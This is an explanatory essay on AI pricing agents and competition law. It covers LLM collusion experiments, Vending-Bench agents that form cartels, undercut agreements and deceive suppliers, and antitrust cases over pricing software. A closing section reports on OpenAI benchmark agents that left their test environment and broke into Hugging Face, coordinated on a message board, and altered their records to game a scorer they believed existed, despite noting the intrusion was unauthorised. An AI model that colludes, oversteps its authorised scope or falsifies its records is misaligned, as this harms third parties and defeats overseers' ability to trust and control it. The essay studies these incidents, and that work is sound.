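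Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79 dollars and the average profit was 27.19, a profit gain of 0.43. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another study, in which firms run by language models divided a market by specialising in different products, without exchanging messages.

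A merchant could easily write either of these prompts in good faith. Fish and colleagues imagine a cautious merchant who first asks the model whether it will collude. When they asked ChatGPT, it answered that it would not. A prompt to pursue long-run profit is therefore poor evidence that anyone wanted to overcharge customers. The evidence would be stronger if the merchant had tried several prompts and kept the one that made a rival's prices rise.

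### Vending-machine agents that discussed prices

Agents that can write to their rivals may propose a cartel. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* reports messages between sellers in a simulated auction, including "Plan: each of us asks $102 this round to lift clearing price." Such a proposal goes beyond tacit collusion and is far better evidence than a table of prices.

The longest series of such experiments comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money in its bank account at the end. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

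Results have varied widely between models. Claude World reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, then praised its own "pricing coordination". Opus 4.8, a later model, declined to collude, and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning that collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused for ethical reasons. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 proposed collusion in the arena and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

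In a July 2026 game, three AI agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and the one running on GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). The other two ran on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and all three emailed one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). They knew that they were competing with other AIs but not which ones, TechFeed reports.

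Sol's offer looks like a way to get its rivals to hold their prices while it undercut them by a cent. Sol may instead have meant to keep the agreement and changed its mind once the others had accepted. An investigator could rerun the game from just before the proposal, with the rivals' prices already fixed at 2.15. If Sol stopped proposing a price floor but still charged 2.14, that would support the first explanation.

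The cartel is best described as emergent harm with agent-level intention, because it could form without anyone at Andon Labs wanting one. A company that uses such a model may be in a different position. If its managers have read that the model formed cartels in most test runs and still give it competitors' email addresses, they can hardly call the risk unforeseeable.

These games are a poor guide to how often agents would collude in real shops. Only the final balance counts towards the score, and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that a model may excuse bad behaviour if it thinks no real people are affected. Models that do not collude may still behave badly in other ways. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported no collusion among those three models in four arena games, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories,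 and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

### Auditing prices for regret

A regulator often has a firm's prices but not its program or messages. For such cases, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging other prices while its rivals' prices stayed as they were.

Suppose a seller charges 10 dollars for an item that costs it 6 and sells 10 a day, earning 40 dollars. At 9 dollars it would have sold 18 and earned 54, so its regret is 14 dollars a day. A competitive seller should soon notice and cut its price, but a cartel member or a program that had learned to expect retaliation would keep the price at 10 dollars. The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so it counts the profit that the cartel member or the program gives up each day by not undercutting them.

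The simplest version compares a seller's record with the best single price it could have charged throughout. This can miss a seller that charges too much on some days and too little on others, because there may be no single price that would have done better overall. The audit therefore uses calibrated regret, which checks, for each price the seller charged, whether a different price would have earned more on the same days. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, give another reason for the stricter measure: a rival can manipulate a program that meets only the simpler standard into charging high prices.

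The auditor also has to know what the seller would have earned at other prices. If the seller never charged 9 dollars, its records may not show how many items it would have sold at that price. The 2024 test therefore requires data that allow such comparisons, so in practice a seller must sometimes try other prices. The refined version handles the remaining uncertainty by using the highest regret consistent with the data.

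Failing the audit is evidence that a seller did not price in its own interest, given what its rivals charged, but it doesn't show that anyone intended this. The two booksellers whose programs raised the price of a paperback to 23 million dollars would have failed badly, because either could have made a sale by charging less. A seller could also fail because of a broken data feed, or because its language model had settled on a price above the monopoly level.

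Passing the audit does not prove innocence either. The supplier whose agent invented a shortage of pumps would probably pass, since the factory paid the higher price and a lower price would have earned the supplier less. A program can also cheat the audit by pretending to have higher costs than it does, as Hartline and colleagues show. If the seller in the example claimed that the item cost 8 dollars, it would appear to earn 20 dollars a day at a price of 10 dollars and only 18 at a price of 9, so the audit would find no regret about the higher price.

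An auditor could compare the costs that would justify a firm's prices with the costs in its accounts. Suppose the accounts list a cost of 6 dollars per item, but someone has entered 8 in the pricing program. That person may have wanted to disguise a high price, or may have added a share of the rent to the cost of each item, as many businesses do. The program's change history would show who entered the figure and when, and a message to a competitor on the same day would make the rent explanation less convincing.

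## Pricing software in court and what proves an agreement

If the seller who entered the false cost did write to a competitor that day, a court would probably give the message more weight than the price. Competition law lets most firms charge as much as they like, provided they decide alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements between firms and "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement.

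### Why matching prices prove little

Two petrol stations face each other across a road. If one cuts its price, the other sees the sign and follows within the hour, and both earn less. Each owner can work this out alone, so both leave the price where it is. This is tacit collusion, and drivers may pay as much as a cartel would charge. The appeal judgment in FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* explains that firms that act alike because they have watched one another do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

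Prices often move together for reasons other than an agreement, such as a rise in the price of crude oil. Parallel pricing without an agreement is also hard to remedy, because a court can order two owners to stop meeting but can hardly order one to ignore how the other will react. American claimants therefore look for "plus factors", meaning evidence that makes an agreement more likely than independent decisions. One example is conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same.

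Once claimants prove that competitors agreed to fix prices, an American court does not consider the agreement's effects or what the parties intended. Lawyers call such agreements illegal per se. Most other restraints come under the "rule of reason", which requires a detailed look at how they affect competition. Neither test is the same as asking whether anyone intended harm. Owners who fix prices to save a struggling trade break the law even if they bear drivers no ill will. It is legal for an owner to hope for high prices without agreeing with anyone.

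### Poster sellers who put their agreement into code

The clearest agreement among the software cases was about poster prices. In April 2015 David Topkins, a former executive of an online retailer, agreed to plead guilty to price fixing. The Department of Justice charged that he and other sellers on Amazon Marketplace had conspired from about September 2013 to January 2014. They used ordinary commercial software that collected competitors' prices and applied the seller's pricing rules. The sellers first agreed on prices, then wrote code that made the software follow the agreement. Topkins accepted a $20,000 fine and promised to cooperate with the investigation. This was the department's first criminal case against a conspiracy specifically targeting e-commerce.

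Using software made no legal difference because the poster sellers agreed before the code was written, but it could have made the agreement harder to prove. The two booksellers of 2011 also used automatic pricing on Amazon and reacted to each other's prices, apparently without any contact. An expert who had only the poster sellers' rules might have been unable to rule out that their programs were also copying each other's prices without an agreement. A conspirator willing to testify can describe the conversation and the agreement that the rules were written to carry out.

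### A discount cap in a mailbox

Lithuanian travel agencies coordinated their discounts with much less contact. They sold holidays through a shared online booking system called Eturas. In August 2009 the system's administrator told them through the system's internal mail that discounts on online bookings would range from 0 to 3 per cent. The system then automatically reduced larger discounts. According to the judgment that EU Law Radar reproduces, an agency had to take extra technical steps to offer more than 3 per cent.

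Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017). The fines totalled 1.6 million euros, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ rules that an automatic fee discount cap could amount to a concerted practice*, and a court in Vilnius later reduced them because the agencies had been passive. The agencies appealed again. Nobody had evidence that they had discussed the discount cap among themselves, and some denied having read the message.

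The Court of Justice ruled in January 2016, in *C 74/14 / Judgment*, that a court may presume an agency took part if it was aware of the message. The agency can rebut this presumption by showing that it publicly distanced itself, reported the cap to the authorities or systematically gave bigger discounts. Proof that the administrator sent the message isn't enough by itself to show that an agency knew of it, but a court may combine it with other evidence. The Lithuanian Supreme Administrative Court applied this guidance to the agencies later that year.

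Silence can amount to cooperation because an agency that reads such a message learns that its competitors have received it too, and can stop worrying that they will offer 5 per cent. An agency that never opened its mail has no such assurance, even though the cap affects its customers in the same way. The price data would look identical for both agencies, so the evidence that distinguishes them is a record of who opened the message and when.

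### Landlords who gave RealPage their data

American lawyers would describe Eturas as a possible hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The hub is a central firm, the spokes are its separate dealings with competitors, and the rim is an understanding among those competitors. Without that understanding, the competitors are only customers of the same firm and have not conspired with one another.

The largest dispute over a rim concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). They alleged that landlords supplied confidential data on rents and leases, and that the software used it to recommend rents to their competitors.

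In December 2023 the federal court in Nashville refused to dismiss the main case, relying heavily on the landlords' data sharing. Each landlord had given RealPage commercially sensitive figures knowing that RealPage required the same from its competitors and would use everyone's figures in its recommendations. A landlord acting alone would have good reason to keep those figures from a firm that advised its rivals. However, firms also contribute to industry surveys to see the results, so sharing data does not show that a landlord promised to follow the recommended rent. The court treated the case under the rule of reason, not as price fixing per se.

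The Department of Justice's 2024 complaint against RealPage contained more direct evidence. One landlord had written that he liked the product because it used other subscribers' data to suggest rents, and had called this "classic price fixing". This is strong evidence of what that landlord understood, but much weaker evidence of what other customers knew, which claimants would have had to prove separately.

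The defendants who settled the tenants' main case agreed to a $359,925,000 fund and to changes in their business practices, while denying wrongdoing, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. No jury decided the case. The fund is for people who paid rent on a home covered by the software at any time between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025. The court approved the settlements as fair, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 that Strupp cites.

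RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Under the proposed terms, its software could no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, and any confidential data used to train it had to be at least 12 months old. The terms also required RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. Common Dreams quotes an antitrust advocate who dismissed the settlement as "BS".

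The separate rule on training data matters because a trained model can carry what it has learned from a competitor's leases into its recommendations without accessing those leases again. An inspector who checked only the data the software read on the day would miss this. The 12-month limit reduces the problem but probably does not remove it, since year-old leases still show how tenants in a district respond to a rent increase.

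Other RealPage cases have continued separately. A Blackstone subsidiary will pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and Willow Bridge has also settled with the Department of Justice in the same federal lawsuit (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). The District of Columbia has settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). Its case against RealPage and others is still open, but a judge has cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027 (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

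### What Yardi's software showed

Tenants made similar allegations against Yardi, a Californian company that also sells rent-setting software. In the Californian state case *Mach v. Yardi*, the court granted the defendants summary judgment, meaning it found no factual dispute worth a trial. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) dates the order to 6 October 2025. Inside Class Actions describes it as the first decision at that stage on algorithmic price fixing, and reports that the court relied on "critical" evidence about how the program worked, which Yardi had produced early in the case. This evidence persuaded the court that the program did not use one landlord's confidential data to recommend another's rents.

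A federal case in Seattle, *Duffy v. Yardi*, has gone better for tenants. In December 2024 Judge Robert Lasnik let the case proceed and ruled that collusion through an algorithm can be price fixing per se, according to A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case* (2024). In March 2026 the court dropped ten out-of-state defendants because it lacked jurisdiction over them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties* (2026). In October 2026 the court largely denied Yardi's request for summary judgment and let the tenants seek evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*.

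The two courts' different approaches are easier to understand if one separates how the software worked from whether the landlords agreed to fix prices. Examining the program can show that it never pooled data, which removes the tenants' best plus factor, but it can't reveal what landlords said to one another. An agreement among competitors to follow the advice of a program that used only public prices would still be price-fixing.

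### One hotel program in two cities

Casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. Guests in both cities sued, and the two federal appeal courts reached opposite results. At that stage of a case, an American court assumes that the claimants' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so neither court had to decide what the hotels had done.

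The Las Vegas hotels adopted the software one at a time between 2004 and about 2014. It took in each hotel's prices and occupancy, recommended a room rate at least daily and could upload the rate automatically. Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90 per cent of its recommendations. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and argued instead that the separate licences had together raised prices.

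The appeal court rejected this in August 2025. It compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. Each hotel might then charge extra for a late check-out but would still want to take customers from the others. The court also thought a hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusted them or wanted to save effort. In a footnote, it warned that its analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports.

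In July 2026 the appeal court for New Jersey revived the Atlantic City case. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to what the guests alleged:

| | Las Vegas, *Gibson v. Cendyn* | Atlantic City, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in dispute on appeal | Each hotel's licence with Cendyn | An understanding among the hotels to follow the software |
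| Confidential data | No allegation that one hotel's data influenced another's rates | The software pooled the hotels' current prices and occupancy |
| Rejecting a recommendation | Staff needed permission, but hotels had no duty to accept | Hotels could override only in "extreme circumstances", and the software scored how often they did |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case continues |

Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims survive if claimants allege pooled confidential data and fail if they don't. That rule doesn't settle whether Cendyn's program actually pooled the data, and the answer is the same for both cities unless the program worked differently in each. The Atlantic City court made no finding on this, so the hotels may still win the way Yardi did in California.

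The other evidence in the Atlantic City case could also be explained in two ways. The guests say that room rates rose together while occupancy fell. A cartel would accept emptier hotels to get higher rates, but so might a single hotel that had found its old rates too low. The Las Vegas judges noted that preferring profit to full rooms is not anticompetitive. It is more useful to ask whether a hotel would have accepted the recommended rate if it had expected its competitors to charge less. If so, it did not need their cooperation, but if it would have charged less than the recommendation, its willingness to follow suggests that it was counting on the others. Internal emails and the reasons staff gave for overriding recommendations could help to show which was the case.

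The scoring of overrides may be the guests' best evidence, because a vendor that has promised every hotel that the others will hold their rates needs to know who is deviating. If the vendor only sells advice, it has little reason to care whether customers take it, except to learn how good the advice was. The guests would still have to show which purpose the scores served.

The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, argued after the Las Vegas decision that the court had wrongly exempted a whole category of contracts from the rule of reason. It cited a consensus among experts that shared pricing software can raise prices and help firms collude. The court was probably right that a hotel does not harm competition merely by buying advice. But the court's comparison with a research firm fits less well when the adviser recommends actual prices every day to most of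 the hotels on the street and sees how each one responds.

### What California and New York changed

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, makes these cases easier to bring without abandoning the need for an agreement. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not, to recommend or influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal. It also forbids doing so while coercing someone to adopt the recommended price, and a claimant can prove this without showing any agreement among competitors. A vendor that penalised hotels for overriding its rates would risk liability under this rule, though courts have not settled how much pressure amounts to coercion.

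AB 325 also reduces what a claimant must allege in a complaint under California's antitrust statute. The complaint needs facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but it doesn't need facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could matter a great deal because claimants usually get access to the software and internal messages only after a court declines to dismiss the case. The change may help claimants less in federal courts, which normally apply their own pleading rules.

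New York went further, but only for homes. Its law took effect in December 2025 and was the first statewide ban of its kind, according to Multifamily Dive. It targets software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting data from several landlords, processing it and recommending rents or other terms. One provision made it unlawful for a landlord to set rents based on these recommendations. A prosecutor using that provision would have to prove what the software did and that the landlord followed its recommendations. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the landlord had an understanding with its competitors, an issue that took years of litigation in the RealPage cases.

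RealPage sued before the law took effect, and on 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni suspended that provision while the case continues. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that Caproni treated a software recommendation as commercial speech, which the US constitution protects to some extent. The state therefore has to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose, and she thought it would probably fail. She called the decision a "close call" and RealPage only "marginally" likely to win, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*.

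New York's attorney general had argued that a landlord's use of the recommendations creates a hub-and-spoke arrangement, which makes the recommendation part of the illegal conduct (MLex, 2026). This argument presupposes an agreement, which claimants elsewhere have had to prove. A landlord who follows advice drawn from several buildings has not necessarily reached an understanding with their owners. But legislators often ban conduct because it makes a harm likely, without requiring proof of the harm every time. The attorney general asked Caproni in October to reconsider (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*), and RealPage has opposed the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

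### Prices that programs learn to coordinate

These statutes are written for competitors that share something, such as a pricing program or a vendor that pools their data. In the laboratory experiments on learned pricing, and perhaps in the German petrol market, each seller had its own program, the programs tracked one another's prices, and no vendor pooled the sellers' data. AB 325 might apply if two shops gave competitors' public prices to the same general-purpose language model, since both would be using the same method. But a claimant would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion.

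Courts may have to decide what counts as agreement sooner for agents that can read and write messages. Suppose a Lithuanian travel agency had let an AI agent manage its mailbox, and the agent had opened the message about the 3 per cent cap and adjusted the agency's offers without anyone there seeing the message. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee working under the firm's control. On that view, the agency would be responsible for what its agent did, and might also count as aware of the message. The vending-machine agents' agreement on a minimum price would be more serious, because the agents exchanged proposals and acceptances. An American court would first have to decide whether a company can conspire through a program that no manager had authorised to agree to anything.

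When the programs exchange nothing except prices, there is no message to attribute to anyone, and lawyers disagree about what to do.

Some would extend the ban to the result. *Hotel Pricing Amici Warn Antitrust Law Must Keep Up With AI* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that two advocacy groups filed briefs for the Atlantic City guests, warning that AI will let cartels avoid the law unless courts look at the effect on prices rather than at human action. Their best argument is that courts looked for meetings and messages because human rivals usually needed them to keep a cartel together. If programs can keep one together without meetings or messages, that evidence will disappear while customers go on paying the cartel price. Firms would also have an incentive to choose software that leaves no messages. The Atlantic City judges recognised part of this danger and observed that pricing tools may let competitors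 coordinate "without ever communicating with each other".

The classic reply dates from 1962, when Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that a firm which takes its rivals' likely reactions into account is behaving as any sensible firm would. To comply with a ban on doing so, it would have to ignore those reactions when setting prices, and a court that enforced the ban would become a price regulator. Learning programs strengthen this objection in one way. A petrol station owner knows why he is leaving his price alone, whereas a shopkeeper who told a program to seek profit may have no idea that it has learned to avoid a price war. It seems unfair to punish the shopkeeper for a strategy he neither chose nor could have recognised.

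That defence weakens once an audit shows the firm that its program punishes competitors who undercut its prices. The firm can then retrain or replace the program, so keeping it is a choice, even if the firm has made no agreement with anyone.

A third group would regulate how the programs work. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing algorithms with certain collusive properties, whether or not anyone had agreed to use them. His strongest point is that a program contains its pricing strategy, so investigators can run it with different prices to see what it does. When a manager plans to punish a rival's price cut, the plan exists only in the manager's head, and courts have had to infer it from meetings and messages. A ban on specific behaviour also answers much of Turner's objection, because the firm can test for that behaviour in advance and a court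 does not have to name the right price.

The behaviour is hard to describe because a program that cuts its price after a competitor does may be punishing the competitor or competing for customers. A rule against all such cuts would protect high prices. A better rule might cover only cuts that lose money immediately and make sense only if they teach the competitor to keep its prices high. Even that rule would have mixed results with the trained programs in the laboratory, which also cut their prices after a rival raised its own.

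Of these proposals, design rules seem the most promising for prices that nobody agreed on, because a firm would know what to change before it did any harm. The rules would probably apply first to large sellers that can afford the tests. American legislators would have to consider Caproni's ruling, although a rule about how a firm sets its own prices may be easier to defend than one about the advice a vendor gives. Regulators would have to test each seller's prompt as well as the language model, because a few words in the instructions changed the price in the GPT-4 experiment.

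## What investigators learned from the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Economists had to interfere with their pricing programs to find out why prices stayed high, because they couldn't read the reasons from a table of numbers. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and investigators eventually read it. Three groups investigated the attack one after another, and each had evidence that the previous one lacked.

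### An attack by an unknown party

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 that AI agents had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. Staff used an AI model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. They had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish investigators from attackers, blocked their requests.

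The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models whose developer had switched off their safeguards for a test. Investigators could tell from the logs what the agents had done but not who had set them running. A criminal gang, a hostile government or a careless researcher could have left the same traces. Hugging Face did not know which AI model was behind the attack and named two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or a freely available model without restrictions. Both suggest a person who wanted an AI model for attacking others.

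By late July, Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took from 9 to 13 July, using logs they had left on an outside computer. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary. The only customer content the agents had read was five datasets, which seemed connected to two tests of hacking ability, ExploitGym and CyberGym. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to cheat on ExploitGym by stealing the solutions. The choice of datasets is fairly strong evidence of that motive, since a thief looking for things to sell would have had little reason to stop at those five. But OpenAI had come forward by then and was contributing to the timeline, so Hugging Face did not have to infer the motive from the logs alone.

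According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee named Carreira noticed that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services included a setting that only simulates the command. Carreira concluded that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things". That may well be right, but an attacker can also use simulated commands to learn what real ones could do. The logs could not show whether the agents were being careful or preparing for something worse.

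### OpenAI recognises its own agents

The agents belonged to OpenAI, but the company did not know this when the news broke. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents misbehaving inside the company's own research systems, but they did not at first connect these agents to the attack.

OpenAI's August technical report describes how investigators linked the agents to the attack. The agents had stored files in an outside account, and some of those files contained credentials for Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also come across the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The credentials alone might have been a coincidence, since many people can obtain the same stolen credentials,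 but the account and the server name made that very unlikely.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during an internal run of ExploitGym. In each task in this benchmark, an AI agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents left their test environment, and some changed records of what they had done. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym".

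Learning that the agents were OpenAI's made it much less likely that a person had ordered the attack. OpenAI was their developer, operator and principal, and it had nothing obvious to gain from breaking into Hugging Face. But this did not explain why the agents had attacked. They might have mistaken Hugging Face's servers for part of the test, for example, or they might have known the servers were off limits and gone ahead anyway.

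### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board.

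OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents' original instructions told them to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail. This is the best evidence that nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack.

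How OpenAI chose the transcripts affected what the investigators could learn. On their second visit they had about 285, most of which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger scale and found that the set covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen because the agent had used the board. The investigators could then trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them, and nearly all the others to a particular agent. They did not learn until this visit that some agents had successfully altered their records.

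### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues found that most agents were more interested in how OpenAI would score the test than in its solutions. Both companies had concluded in July that the agents were after the solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scoring worked.

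The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI was using a scoring program that read transcripts. An agent could have passed just by submitting the flag. Their mistake helps explain the attack, because agents that could already produce the answer would otherwise have had little reason to steal it.

To see how common each motive was, the investigators had an AI tool read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several motives.

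| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

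The tool classified about 60 per cent of the agents as motivated mainly by the scoring system, and about 30 per cent as motivated mainly by solutions or other agents' runs. Wijk and colleagues caution that these two motives are often hard to separate, since a record of another run might reveal both a solution and how OpenAI had scored it. They did not have time to check the tool's work in detail.

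The sample also has limits that better checking would not remove. The agents that joined during the busiest hour may have had different reasons from the few that started the attack. To show that interest in the scoring led agents to join, one would also want to compare them with agents that stayed out, but there were few of those, because more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined.

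The low figure for helping others is a little surprising, because agents often posted discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran risky experiments on themselves to get information for the rest. One agent with a large budget left hesitated when others asked it to end its run for such an experiment. It agreed after reasoning that its own chances were probably close to zero already, and called the sacrifice "rational", so generosity may not fully explain its choice.

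OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, so some agents may have taken assignments on the board as instructions and obeyed them, rather than deciding to help. This would resemble a prompt injection with no person behind it. Other agents had only a vague idea of what they would gain from the attack. The agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new, even if every attempt they recorded had failed.

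### Signs that the agents knew the attack was off limits

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to search between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents recognised their actions were unintended. Many agents said so. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of its task.

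The transcripts show that these agents had not innocently misunderstood the limits of the test. They do not show what proportion of the 700 attackers understood those limits, because the sample was small and came from the earlier set of transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected for signs of the break-in.

A few agents held back. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed away from it. A second had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either because of what the investigators paraphrased as "huge ethical risks", though it kept exploring with stolen credentials. Its reasoning fits Carreira's observation about the simulated commands. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into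 giving access), and the third agent dropped the idea.

The agents who respected the veto were in the middle of a much more serious intrusion. They could recognise a limit and keep to it, so an inability to follow rules does not explain the rest of their conduct. But such restraint was rare. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one.

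Courts often treat a person's attempt to hide an act as a sign that they knew it was wrong. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained altered results. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool a scoring program they believed existed, and the successful alterations were small tests. Attempts to deceive people were rarer and weaker, such as giving a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. The alterations are therefore good evidence that the agents expected to be disqualified for cheating, but weaker evidence of how they regarded the harm to Hugging Face.

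### How far to trust the reasoning

Nearly all of this evidence about motives comes from chains of thought, which can mislead, as the blackmail experiment and the vending-machine emails showed. A chain of thought may include a reason that didn't affect what the model did, or omit one that did.

The reasoning of the Hugging Face agents is more convincing in some respects. They wrote openly about cheating, which they had good reason to hide from the scoring program. Many of them wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found none that planned to falsify its reasoning. One agent seemed to think its reasoning might not be recorded. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on its models' chains of thought, so the models have had less opportunity to learn what kind of reasoning looks good. Their reasoning would probably become less convincing if developers began to reward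 reasoning that appears innocent.

The agents' reasoning is also better evidence of what they knew than of why they acted. An agent that writes that the user has authorised only the target server must have registered that limit in some form. It is harder to establish whether the agent then attacked for the reason it gave. An investigator would want to check whether its behaviour changed once attacking no longer served that reason.

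In one suggestive case, the agent that handed out the most work on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also run part of the test. It assigned other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. The whole attack also slowed on 12 July, when the searches had produced little of use, but by then many agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably shut them down.

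A rerun would be a better test of the main model's motives. Investigators could give the agents a full description of the scoring at the start and count how many still attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, a sensible precaution against another attack, so neither the outside investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could run it.

In preliminary results from a related OpenAI experiment, a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. But different instructions may change what an agent wants as well as what it is willing to do, so this result can't establish what the original agents were trying to achieve.

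### What the outside investigators could not check

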